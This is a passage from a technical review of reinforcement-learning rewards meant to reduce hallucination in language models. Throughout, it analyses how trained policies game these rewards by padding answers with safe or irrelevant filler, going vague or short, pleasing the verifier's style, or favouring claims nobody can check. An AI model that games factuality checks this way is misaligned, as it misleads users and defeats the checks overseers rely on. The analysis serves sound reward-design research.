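A claim raises the expected value of the term if its chance of passing is higher than the term's current value. If an answer scores 0.7, adding a claim with more than a 70% chance of passing raises its expected score, and adding one with a lower chance reduces it. A policy can therefore improve by dropping doubtful details, which is what factuality training is supposed to encourage, or by adding statements that are almost certain to pass. General facts about immigration law are more likely to pass than facts about Leon Wildes.

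### The results

Xilun Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before the online stage, they had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on the answer with the highest precision for each question. They tested the trained model on six benchmarks, which include biographies, real user questions and prompts chosen because language models often get them wrong.

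Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. Unsupported claims fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons (the win rate). Chen and colleagues report a 23% increase in supported claims, but the original model's figures on the six benchmarks average 24.1, not the reported 23.5, which would make the increase about 20%.

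Part of the gain in precision came from fine-tuning, which raised precision to 55.9% but reduced supported claims to 17.5. The online stage then added 12.2 points of precision and raised supported claims above their level before fine-tuning. A later section covers the comparison with offline training by DPO.

The results behind these averages differ widely between benchmarks. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers of several paragraphs, precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4% while the number of supported claims hardly changed, and the win rate was 65.2%. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-verified prompts, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2, by far the largest increase, but the win rate was only 47.1%. One possible reason is that the extra claims were often irrelevant, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many claims were relevant.

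The paper gives one example in full, a pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model's answer has many names, dates and numbers, and many of them are wrong. For example, it lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model's answer is more reliable but vaguer. It names no founder or staff and omits the number of emergency visits, though it adds a correct street address. It also states both the address and the hospital's founding as a refuge for the poor twice, although the original answer repeats itself too.

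### Removing and adding the terms

To see what each term contributed, Xilun Chen and colleagues trained further models with different weights. The results are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
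| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the run that rewarded only precision, supported claims increased from 23.5 to 30.0. One might have expected short answers instead, as with the news summaries, and Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for factuality alone can make answers much shorter. The win rate fell to 43.5%, which they attribute to facts that were less relevant to the question. The policy seems to have improved its precision partly by adding safe statements, as the break-even condition would predict.

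Adding the detail term raised both precision and detail, even though it encouraged the policy to include less certain claims, which should have lowered precision. The resulting model had the highest precision in the table and the second-highest supported-claim count, behind the last row. But its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, dropped to 36.9%, the lowest in the table. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

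The increase from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims is surprisingly large, since it adds only about 0.002 to the detail term at a λ of 0.01. Most of the added reward must have come from higher precision, which training could have improved without the detail term. Chen and colleagues give a single result for each setting and don't report how much repeated runs vary, so part of the difference between these two models may be due to chance.

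Replacing the detail term with the relevance verdict raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with rewarding precision alone, it lowered precision by 1.6 points and produced one fewer supported claim per answer. This is the main model, so the headline results come from only two of the reward's three parts, with the detail term's weight, λ, set to zero.

The last two models show the trade-off between precision, detail and relevance more directly. With a λ of 0.01, the policy made 13% more supported claims than the main model, while its precision was one point lower and its win rate stayed just above 50%. With a λ of 0.1, it made 52% more supported claims but also 57% more unsupported ones, and its win rate fell to 45.7%. The break-even condition helps explain the extra errors. For an answer with the main model's average claim counts, an additional claim needs a 71% chance of passing to break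 even when λ is zero, but only 63% when λ is 0.1.

Chen and colleagues consider a λ of 0 or 0.01 reasonable, depending on whether users prefer direct answers or additional related information. A reader looking for a hospital's address and a student writing an essay about its history would presumably prefer different answers, but the reward applies the same weights to both.

### Why filler can still pay

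Suppose an answer makes ten claims, all relevant, and the judge finds support for eight. The first term of the reward is 8/11, or 0.727. If the policy adds ten true filler claims, the term rises to 18/21, or 0.857. That gain of 0.130 is larger than the 0.1 the relevance verdict adds under the main model's settings, so the total reward goes up even if the answer loses the verdict because of the filler.

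The balance depends on the length and precision of the original answer. The table shows the effect of adding the same ten filler claims to three answers, assuming that each answer wins the relevance verdict without them and loses it with them. The middle answer's claim counts are the main model's averages.

| Original answer | Reward without filler | Reward with ten filler claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
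| 1 of 3 claims supported | 0.250 + 0.1 = 0.350 | 11/14 = 0.786 | +0.436 |
| 29.0 of 39.8 claims supported | 0.711 + 0.1 = 0.811 | 39.0/50.8 = 0.768 | −0.043 |
| 8 of 10 claims supported | 0.727 + 0.1 = 0.827 | 18/21 = 0.857 | +0.030 |

The long answer needs 22 filler claims to make up for the lost verdict, whereas the answer with ten claims needs only seven. Filler raises the reward most when the policy can make few supported claims about the subject, because errors then make up a larger share of the answer. The question about Leon Wildes was probably such a case.

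These calculations assume that filler turns a certain win into a certain loss, but a few extra paragraphs may only make a win somewhat less likely. In the long answer, ten filler claims add 0.057 to the first term, so they raise the expected reward unless they reduce the chance of winning by more than 57 percentage points. If the padded answer is still better than the original model's, the filler doesn't reduce the reward for winning.

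The relevance term restored the win rate, but a rough estimate from the published results suggests that it did not do so by removing the reward advantage of filler. Under the main model's reward, a model's average reward is approximately its precision plus a tenth of its win rate. This gives 0.681 + 0.054 = 0.735 for the main model and 0.745 + 0.037 = 0.782 for the model trained on precision and detail. The model with the least relevant answers would therefore have received a higher reward than the model trained on this reward. The estimate ignores the added 1 in the denominator and uses GPT-4o's preferences in place of the training judge's. However, the two models' win rates under the training judge would have to differ by 64 points to reverse the order, and they differed by 17.5 under GPT-4o.

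Both findings can hold because a training run doesn't necessarily reach the behaviour with the highest reward. The algorithm compares four rollouts at a time and can reinforce only behaviour that appears in them. If two rollouts have similar precision and only one receives the extra 0.1 for relevance, that difference determines which becomes more probable. Over a single pass through about 4,000 questions, many such comparisons could have steered the policy away from padding before it produced responses with enough padding to receive a higher reward. A longer run might lead to different behaviour.

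The win rate, like the relevance verdict, comes from a comparison with the original model's answer, so a win rate above 50% is close to what the third term directly rewards. It also doesn't measure the amount of filler, since an answer can win and still contain several irrelevant paragraphs. Amatya and colleagues counted filler claims directly in a much shorter rerun and found that the reward rose with the number of such claims.

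A higher μ would make padding less attractive. On the same rough estimate, the main model would overtake the padded one at a μ of about 0.37. Xilun Chen and colleagues tried only 0 and 0.1. But a much higher value would make the reward depend heavily on an 8-billion-parameter judge instructed not to check facts. A policy could then earn more reward by writing answers that merely look good to the judge.

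Other rewards also limit padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. An all-or-nothing reward, such as the one Tong Chen and colleagues use, gives no credit for additional supported claims. A reward could also count only claims that are both relevant and supported, which would remove the benefit of filler, but this requires a reliable relevance label for every claim. When Amatya and colleagues audited a language model's relevance labels, the annotators' consensus confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. A policy trained on those labels would lose credit for many claims that belonged in the answer.

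### Who checked the checkers?

Xilun Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the long answers by hand, and they warn that training against one checking system may fit the policy to that system's biases and quirks. As a precaution, they used different models for the final evaluation. Llama 3.3 extracted and verified the claims during training, while the evaluation used the original VeriScore with its own two fine-tuned models. They also replaced the 8-billion-parameter relevance judge with GPT-4o. If the policy had only learned to exploit mistakes peculiar to the training models, its scores should have dropped when the models changed.

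Changing the models doesn't protect against weaknesses in the procedure itself. Both versions of VeriScore give an answer about Leon Wildes credit for a true claim about immigration law, and both can count the same fact twice. A policy that learned to exploit these weaknesses would score well in both training and evaluation. For the news summaries, human raters confirmed that the improvement was real and showed that the classifier had greatly overestimated how many summaries were free of errors. Human raters have not checked the 23-point gain in precision on long answers.

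## Should one error cost an answer its whole reward?

Factual precision gives partial credit, so an answer with nine supported claims and one invented claim still receives a reward of 0.9. Tong Chen and colleagues removed the partial credit. Under their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), an answer receives 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds even one. Other researchers have done the opposite and given each claim its own reward.

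The table shows how precision and the two approaches would score three hypothetical answers if the judge made no mistakes. The last column adds 1 for each correct claim and subtracts 1 for each wrong one.

| Answer | One verdict for the whole answer | Share of correct claims | Sum over claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, all correct | 1 | 1.00 | +10 |
| 10 claims, 9 correct | 0 | 0.90 | +8 |
| 30 claims, 29 correct | 0 | 0.97 | +28 |

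The long answer with a single error ties for last place, comes second or comes first, depending on the reward. Someone who plans to repeat every claim in print has reason to prefer the reward that ties it for last, while someone who wants leads to follow up may prefer the one that ranks it first.

### Withholding partial credit

Adding filler to an answer raises its precision because errors become a smaller share of its claims. It doesn't raise the reward under Binary RAR, because an answer with an error still scores 0 and an error-free answer already scores 1. This is the main reason to expect an all-or-nothing rule to resist reward hacking. Tong Chen and colleagues also argue that a binary verdict leaves less room for the verifier's stylistic biases to affect the score.

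This protection doesn't prevent vagueness. An answer that says "she died in the late eighteenth century" instead of "she died in 1797" is less likely to contain a contradiction, and the all-or-nothing rule rewards both statements equally if both are right.

Tong Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a precision reward based on VeriScore by training two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 4 billion parameters. The hallucination rates below are the percentages of unsupported claims in biographies and in answers to WildHallucinations, a test about real people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. Higher scores are better on the remaining measures. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

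| Measure | 8B original | 8B VeriScore | 8B Binary RAR | 4B original | 4B VeriScore | 4B Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 81.9 | 61.1 | 46.5 |
| Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 50.5 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| Average of the two | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
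| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

For the larger model, the two rewards reduced hallucinations by similar amounts, with a difference of only 0.3 points on WildHallucinations. They differed much more on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points and the Binary RAR model lost 0.8. When Tong Chen and colleagues read the VeriScore model's answers, they found correct but irrelevant information and trivially true general statements, the two kinds of padding described in the previous section.

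Giving the whole answer a single score doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination. In another run, the reward was a language model's rating of general quality, and the 8B model's average hallucination rate rose from 61.9 to 65.4. Correcting a factual error in one sample answer barely changed the rating, because the judge gave more weight to how fully the answer covered the subject.

The comparison between Binary RAR and VeriScore isn't quite even. The Binary RAR runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, but Tong Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 to limit the damage to general skills. Further training might have closed the 3.1-point gap in the 8B model's hallucination rate, though it would probably have lowered the AlpacaEval score even more. On the other hand, the final evaluation used the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims as the VeriScore reward, which should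 have favoured the VeriScore model.

### What the early-stopping rule implies

Training ends if the model's score on any of the ten general benchmarks falls by more than 10%. Tong Chen and colleagues then use the same benchmarks to show that training preserved the model's skills. A method that gradually damaged those skills could pass this test if training stopped early enough.

The stopping rule alone doesn't explain the good result. It would have allowed the 8B model's AlpacaEval score to fall to 49.2, but the score ended at 53.9. The rule also didn't keep every comparison model within the limit, since the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. But because the researchers also used the benchmarks to decide when to end training, the benchmarks are not an independent test of side effects. The results show that Binary RAR can greatly reduce hallucinations before these ten scores fall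 much, but not what would happen in a longer run or to skills outside the benchmarks.

The effects are mixed even within the ten. The 8B model's average rose by 0.6 points, but about two thirds of that came from a 4.0-point gain on one set of reasoning problems, BIG-Bench Hard. The 4B model lost 2.4 points on the same problems. Both models also became slightly worse at following explicit instructions. These changes are small, and some may be due to chance.

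### Fewer claims, nearly as many correct ones

On average, the 8B model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, falling from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong or unsupported claims therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

If the model had dropped claims at random, only about 4.0 correct ones would have remained. It kept more than twice as many, so which claims it dropped must have depended partly on how likely they were to be wrong. This is the best evidence that Binary RAR trained the model to select its claims rather than just write less.

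The averages don't show how the model selected what to include. It may have removed doubtful details from every biography, or it may have written almost nothing about obscure people and left the other biographies much as they were. Tong Chen and colleagues report that the model learned to admit uncertainty about particular people and facts, so both probably happened. Readers would get a shorter biography of everyone in the first case, but almost nothing about some people in the second.

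On AlpacaEval, answers also became shorter, and the language-model judge preferred them about as often as before. The figures in the table are corrected for such judges' tendency to prefer long answers. Without the correction, the win rate fell only from 59.4% to 59.3%.

### How often is a long answer free of errors?

One error is enough to lose the reward, so length matters a great deal. If each claim has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, an answer with n claims is free of errors with probability

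$$P(\text{clean}) = 0.9^n$$

If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct, an answer with ten claims has a 35% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with thirty has a 4% chance. If only error-free answers earn a reward, the shorter answer's expected reward is about eight times as high, although both answers have the same expected precision.

Each extra claim multiplies the chance of a reward by the probability that the claim passes. A claim that is 99% likely to pass still reduces the expected reward by 1%, and no claim can increase it, whereas adding a safe claim can increase a precision reward. Under Binary RAR, only the KL penalty gives the policy an incentive to write long answers.

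The rule also makes it harder to learn from long answers. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward, so a group needs at least one answer without errors and one with an error. The table shows how likely this is with eight rollouts, again assuming independent errors and a perfect judge.

| Accuracy per claim | Claims per answer | Chance that an answer is clean | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
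|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 70% | 30 | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 90% | 30 | 4.2% | 29% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 30 | 74% | 91% |

At 90% accuracy per claim and 30 claims per answer, seven groups in ten are useless because all their answers get the same reward, and the policy has to write about 27 answers for each useful group. With a precision reward, the scores would differ within almost every such group. Tong Chen and colleagues considered Binary RAR inefficient for preparing offline training data, because so many prompts give all zeros or all ones, and did not use it for that purpose.

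In a useful group, a rare clean answer strongly affects the update. If one rollout in eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The update then strongly favours brevity if that rollout passed because it was unusually short, or reinforces an error if it passed because the verifier missed one.

Errors aren't independent, because a model knows some subjects much better than others. Suppose it makes no mistakes on half the subjects and gets 80% of claims right on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but half of all 30-claim answers now have no errors, instead of 4%. This doesn't help GRPO much, because all eight rollouts in a group are about the same subject. Groups on the familiar subjects tie at a reward of 1, and 99% of groups on the unfamiliar ones tie at 0.

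Binary RAR's reward requires only that the verifier find no contradiction in the eight passages it reads, not that every claim have support. This helps explain why the method works on long answers. The original 8B model's biographies had 30 claims, of which only 29% had support. If errors were independent, it would write a fully supported biography about once in ten million billion attempts. The training questions may also have been easier than the test biographies, because they came from ordinary conversations with chatbots.

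A verifier that misses errors makes the reward less sparse. Suppose it catches half of them. At 90% accuracy, each claim then has a 95% chance of passing, and a 30-claim answer passes 21% of the time instead of 4%. The share of mixed groups rises from 29% to 86%. However, four fifths of the passing answers, which training reinforces, contain at least one error. The policy can still learn over many groups, because answers with fewer errors pass more often.

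### What the KL penalty can preserve

The 2026 version of the paper adds a theoretical result. Tong Chen and colleagues show that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less probable while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. One way to see why is to look at the policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty, which has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

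Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, β is the KL coefficient, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every answer with a reward of 1 by the same factor, so if one clean answer was twice as probable as another before training, it still is afterwards. The reward therefore doesn't favor vague clean answers over detailed ones.

An all-or-nothing reward scores all error-free answers equally, which is an advantage over a reward that favours some of them over others. Precision would also do this with a perfect judge, because every error-free answer would score 1. The two rewards differ when the judge makes mistakes, because a judge that requires support for claims may reject obscure facts that a contradiction check would let pass.

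A policy that keeps the starting model's distribution of error-free answers and drops all other answers doesn't preserve the typical answer length. Suppose the starting model writes 10-claim and 30-claim answers equally often, with 90% accuracy per claim. Then 89% of its error-free answers have 10 claims, so the new policy will write 10-claim answers 89% of the time.

The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. A real policy can do this only if it can distinguish clean answers from the rest. If it can't determine whether Wollstonecraft went to Paris in 1792 or 1793, it can't keep the correct biography and drop the other. It can instead learn to leave out the year, and apply this to new questions.

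When the KL coefficient β was 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which reduced its hallucination rate but also its AlpacaEval score. With β at 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The model in this test was probably the 4B one, because the 8B model used 0.001 without losing much on AlpacaEval. If so, the smaller model needed stronger regularization, as the smallest model did in Roit and colleagues' work on news summaries.

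Tong Chen and colleagues' test with the lower coefficient shows that models can cheat by giving shorter answers, although their summary for general readers says models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". The reward doesn't prevent this, so prevention depends on the KL penalty and on stopping training in time.

The penalty looks too small to make long answers the better choice. If the starting model gives a very short answer once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always does so incurs a penalty of β times the logarithm of 1,000. That is 0.007 at the lower coefficient and 0.021 at the higher one, while the reward could rise from 0.04 to nearly 1. Tripling β probably worked by slowing the drift towards short answers, so that the run ended before short answers became the norm. If so, a longer run could shorten the answers further even at the higher coefficient.

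### Three rewards that failed

Tong Chen and colleagues also tried three rewards that share some features with Binary RAR. None preserved general quality as well as Binary RAR did, and their failures help show which features matter.

One experiment used a two-valued reward that gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5. The policy's AlpacaEval score still fell. With such a low threshold, filler can still raise the reward. An answer with four supported claims out of ten fails, but adding three safe claims makes it seven out of thirteen, which passes. A two-valued reward protects against this dilution only if a single error is enough to fail an answer.

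Another was the claim-by-claim reward mentioned earlier, which credits every claim the documents don't contradict. The policy learned to make correct but less relevant statements, which dilute contradicted claims just as well as unsupported statements would.

The last of the three is the most informative, because it kept Binary RAR's verifier, which reads the whole answer, and changed only the scale. The verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, with low numbers for confidence that there was an error, 5 for uncertainty and high numbers for confidence that there was none. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make this worse. If seven rollouts get an 8 and one gets a 9, the last has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only answer in the group without an error. With a two-valued verdict, all eight would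 probably have earned 1, and the policy would have learned nothing from the one-point difference.

Tong Chen and colleagues conclude that Binary RAR works because it evaluates the answer as a whole and gives a binary reward. The rating experiment supports the role of the binary reward. To test whether evaluating the whole answer also matters, an experiment would need to extract the claims, check each one separately, and give a reward of 1 only if none is contradicted. That would keep the all-or-nothing rule and change only how the judge checks the answer.

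### Claims that nobody can check

A contradiction-only rule accepts claims that the documents don't address, which creates an incentive for the policy to make claims that are hard to check.

Suppose a biography of Wollstonecraft could include either the publication date of one of her books, which the policy has a 90% chance of getting right, or an invented conversation with her publisher. The retrieved pages give the date, so a wrong one would be caught and including it carries a 10% risk of losing the whole reward, while including the conversation carries almost no risk because no page mentions it. The reward doesn't favor adding the invention over leaving out both, which is equally safe. But if the KL penalty keeps the policy writing long answers, the policy can protect its reward by replacing checkable details with uncheckable ones.

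The results suggest that the policy didn't switch to uncheckable claims on a large scale. The hallucination rate includes all unsupported claims, even those that the evidence doesn't address. If the policy had merely made that switch, the number of unsupported claims would have stayed high, but in the 8B model's biographies it fell by three quarters. Writing less seems to have been the safest way to avoid contradictions, at least for biographies.

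After training, the average biography contained 13.6 claims, of which 5.0 still lacked support. It would be useful to count how many of these unsupported claims the evidence contradicts and how many it doesn't address, both before and after training. If the rule favours uncheckable claims, the share that the evidence doesn't address should grow. The risk is greater for questions on thinly documented topics, which the training data left out.

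### A reward for each claim

Rewarding each claim separately could correct an answer's mistakes without suppressing its correct claims. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) call their version of this approach reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH) in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*.

Like FActScore, RLFH extracts the statements in an answer and checks each one against passages from Wikipedia. The policy itself judges the statements, a choice that a later section examines. It labels each one correct, wrong or vague (the evidence doesn't settle it), and has separate labels for correct and wrong statements that the answer hedges. It also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5.

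The reward for a statement's truth is

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(\text{truth label}) \times |g(\text{informativeness})|$$

where f and g turn the labels into numbers and α sets the weight. Correct statements earn a positive reward, and wrong or unverifiable ones a negative reward, so RLFH has no loophole for claims that nobody can check. Multiplying by informativeness makes an error about something important more costly than an error about a minor detail.

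A matching algorithm then finds the words in the answer that express the statement and places the reward on the last of those words. In the sentence "Mary Wollstonecraft was born in London and died in Paris", the policy would receive a positive reward at "London" and a negative one at "Paris", because she died in London. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), credits each token only with rewards that come at or after it, so the penalty at "Paris" doesn't count against the correct sentences that follow.

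If the reward depended only on truth, the policy could avoid penalties by saying nothing. RLFH adds a second reward at the end of each sentence, which grows with the logarithm of the sentence's total informativeness and penalizes sentences with little information. However, correct statements now earn a reward, so the policy again has an incentive to add easy ones. RLFH relies on the policy's own informativeness ratings to limit this incentive.

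Wen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset. They compared statement-level rewards with rewards that combined the same feedback for each sentence or for the whole response. The average score in the table is factual precision over three datasets, and the other columns cover biographies, which the models didn't see in training. The pooled share is the average number of correct claims divided by the average number of correct and incorrect claims.

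| Model and reward | Average score | Biography score | Pooled share correct | Biographies attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.639 | 0.487 | 58% | 84% |
| Llama, whole response | 0.647 | 0.516 | 63% | 88% |
| Llama, each sentence | 0.669 | 0.520 | 61% | 92% |
| Llama, each statement | 0.686 | 0.558 | 61% | 79% |
| Qwen, original | 0.638 | 0.467 | 47% | 73% |
| Qwen, whole response | 0.651 | 0.493 | 50% | 65% |
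| Qwen, each sentence | 0.655 | 0.506 | 52% | 64% |
| Qwen, each statement | 0.668 | 0.523 | 53% | 59% |

The average score rises with each step towards finer rewards in both models, which is decent evidence that locating the errors helps. But the models trained with statement-level rewards also attempted the fewest biographies, so some of the gain may come from declining to write about obscure people, who are harder to describe correctly. For Llama, statement-level rewards gave a higher biography score than sentence-level rewards, but the pooled share of correct claims was no higher.

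The whole-response version in this experiment adds up all the feedback into a single number, so an answer with one error still earns credit for the rest. Because this reward isn't all-or-nothing, the comparison doesn't show whether statement-level rewards would outperform Binary RAR.

### Trusting some verdicts more than others

When each claim has its own reward, a wrong verdict directly rewards a false claim or penalizes a true one. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit this by giving less weight to verdicts that seem unreliable. It trains the model on questions with known answers and checks the factual claims in its reasoning. Part of the reward depends on matching the known answer, so unlike Binary RAR, the method isn't free of human labels.

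GPT-4o extracts the claims and identifies the words that express each one. A smaller verifier estimates how well the supplied evidence supports each claim, and FARCA converts the estimate into a score r between −1 and 1. FARCA then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably rested on that sentence; if not, the verifier may have relied on something else, such as how plausible the claim sounds.

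The size of the change, Δ, determines a weight w between 0 and 1, and the weight determines how much the verdict alters the rollout's original advantage A:

$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right), \qquad \bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose a good rollout has an advantage of +1 but contains a claim with a score of −0.9. If removing the key sentence changes the score by 0.8, the weight is 0.96 and the advantage for the claim's tokens becomes −0.83. Training then makes the claim less likely, even though it makes the rollout as a whole more likely. If removing the sentence does not change the score, the weight is 0.31 and the advantage stays positive, at +0.41. In training, the correction reversed the direction of the update for 10.7% of the claims.

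Xie and colleagues checked the idea against human labels and found that three verifiers were all more accurate on claims whose scores depended more on the key sentence. But the method has a weakness with invented details that the evidence never mentions. The verifier may correctly give such a detail a low score, but removing a sentence can't change that score much, because no sentence was relevant. The method then gives this correct verdict a low weight, as if it were unreliable, and in a good rollout the invented detail becomes more probable, as in the second example. FARCA can therefore be lenient towards the same claims that pass a contradiction check.

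FARCA's gains are modest. On four hallucination tests, it scored an average of 1.75 points higher than the strongest competing method with Qwen2.5-3B and 2.21 points higher with Llama-3.2-3B. Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time from the Qwen version. Spreading the verdicts over whole sentences lowered the average from 25.4 to 24.4, and giving every verdict full weight lowered it by about the same amount. More precise placement and reliability weights each seem to add about one point, though the tests covered only small models answering short questions.

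An unexpected gain in mathematics makes it harder to credit these parts with the improvement in factuality. FARCA raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, to 63.2, compared with 53.2 for ordinary GRPO on the same training data, even though the mathematics problems received no factual feedback. The score stayed at 61.0 or above whichever part Xie and colleagues removed. Most of that gain must come from something common to all the FARCA versions, perhaps the factual reward itself or a difference in how the runs were set up, and the same thing may account for some of the gain in factuality.

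## When does training teach a model to say it does not know?

A policy that is unsure when Wollstonecraft went to Paris can leave the year out of a biography. If it is asked directly for the year, it has to guess or abstain. The rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention determine which of these training encourages.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, answering is better on average than abstaining when

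$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer, c, is 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the answer is more likely right than wrong. The policy needs to be 75% sure when c is 3 and 90% sure when c is 9. If c is 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Tests that count only correct answers work this way. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) for the point that such grading always gives guessing a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this guessing by asking three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None produced the right title or year.

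For any three rewards, the break-even confidence is the difference between the rewards for abstaining and for a wrong answer, divided by the difference between the rewards for a right answer and for a wrong one. The table gives this value for an accuracy-only reward, TruthRL, Binary RAR and the answer-grading part of the reward in *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025).

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Break-even confidence |
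|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

TruthRL and KnowRL train on questions with reference answers, so for them p is the chance that the model's answer matches the reference. For Binary RAR, p is the chance that the verifier finds no contradiction.

### What happens as the break-even point moves

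Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. They kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of the test questions. Some of the figures are sums or differences of published ones.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
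|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Models abstain more as the break-even confidence rises, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 raises abstentions by 9.7 points and lowers correct answers by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the newly declined questions would have been answered correctly. That is between the two break-even points, 50% and 75%. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, since only about 13% of the newly declined questions would have been answered correctly and the formula predicts 25% to 50%. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they show only roughly which questions each model declined.

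Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best. However, they measure success as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what this reward trains the model to maximize. If their measure also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, at about 52 points to 49. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which experiments can't determine.

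GRPO applies the 50% rule by comparing rollouts within a group. An abstention earns 0, so it gains probability whenever the group's average reward is negative, which happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group of eight with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the advantages are +2.33, +0.90 and −0.54 respectively, so the update encourages the abstention as well as the correct answer. When a group contains both a correct answer and an abstention, the update penalizes the abstention only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe all such groups as penalizing it. Across all such groups, abstentions did become rarer during training.

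Without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3% and slightly reduced correct ones, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Nearly all of this benefit came from declining to answer. With documents, the model also became better at answering. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the most accurate models gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

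An alternative is to label the unknown questions in advance. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. Supervised training with "I don't know" as the target for those questions made the model abstain too broadly. It declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the original model mostly solved, whereas the TruthRL model declined 2.7%. Adding a reward to TruthRL for abstaining on the marked questions lowered its score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7, perhaps because, as Wei and colleagues suggest, the marks go out of date as the model learns.

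### When abstaining earns as much as being right

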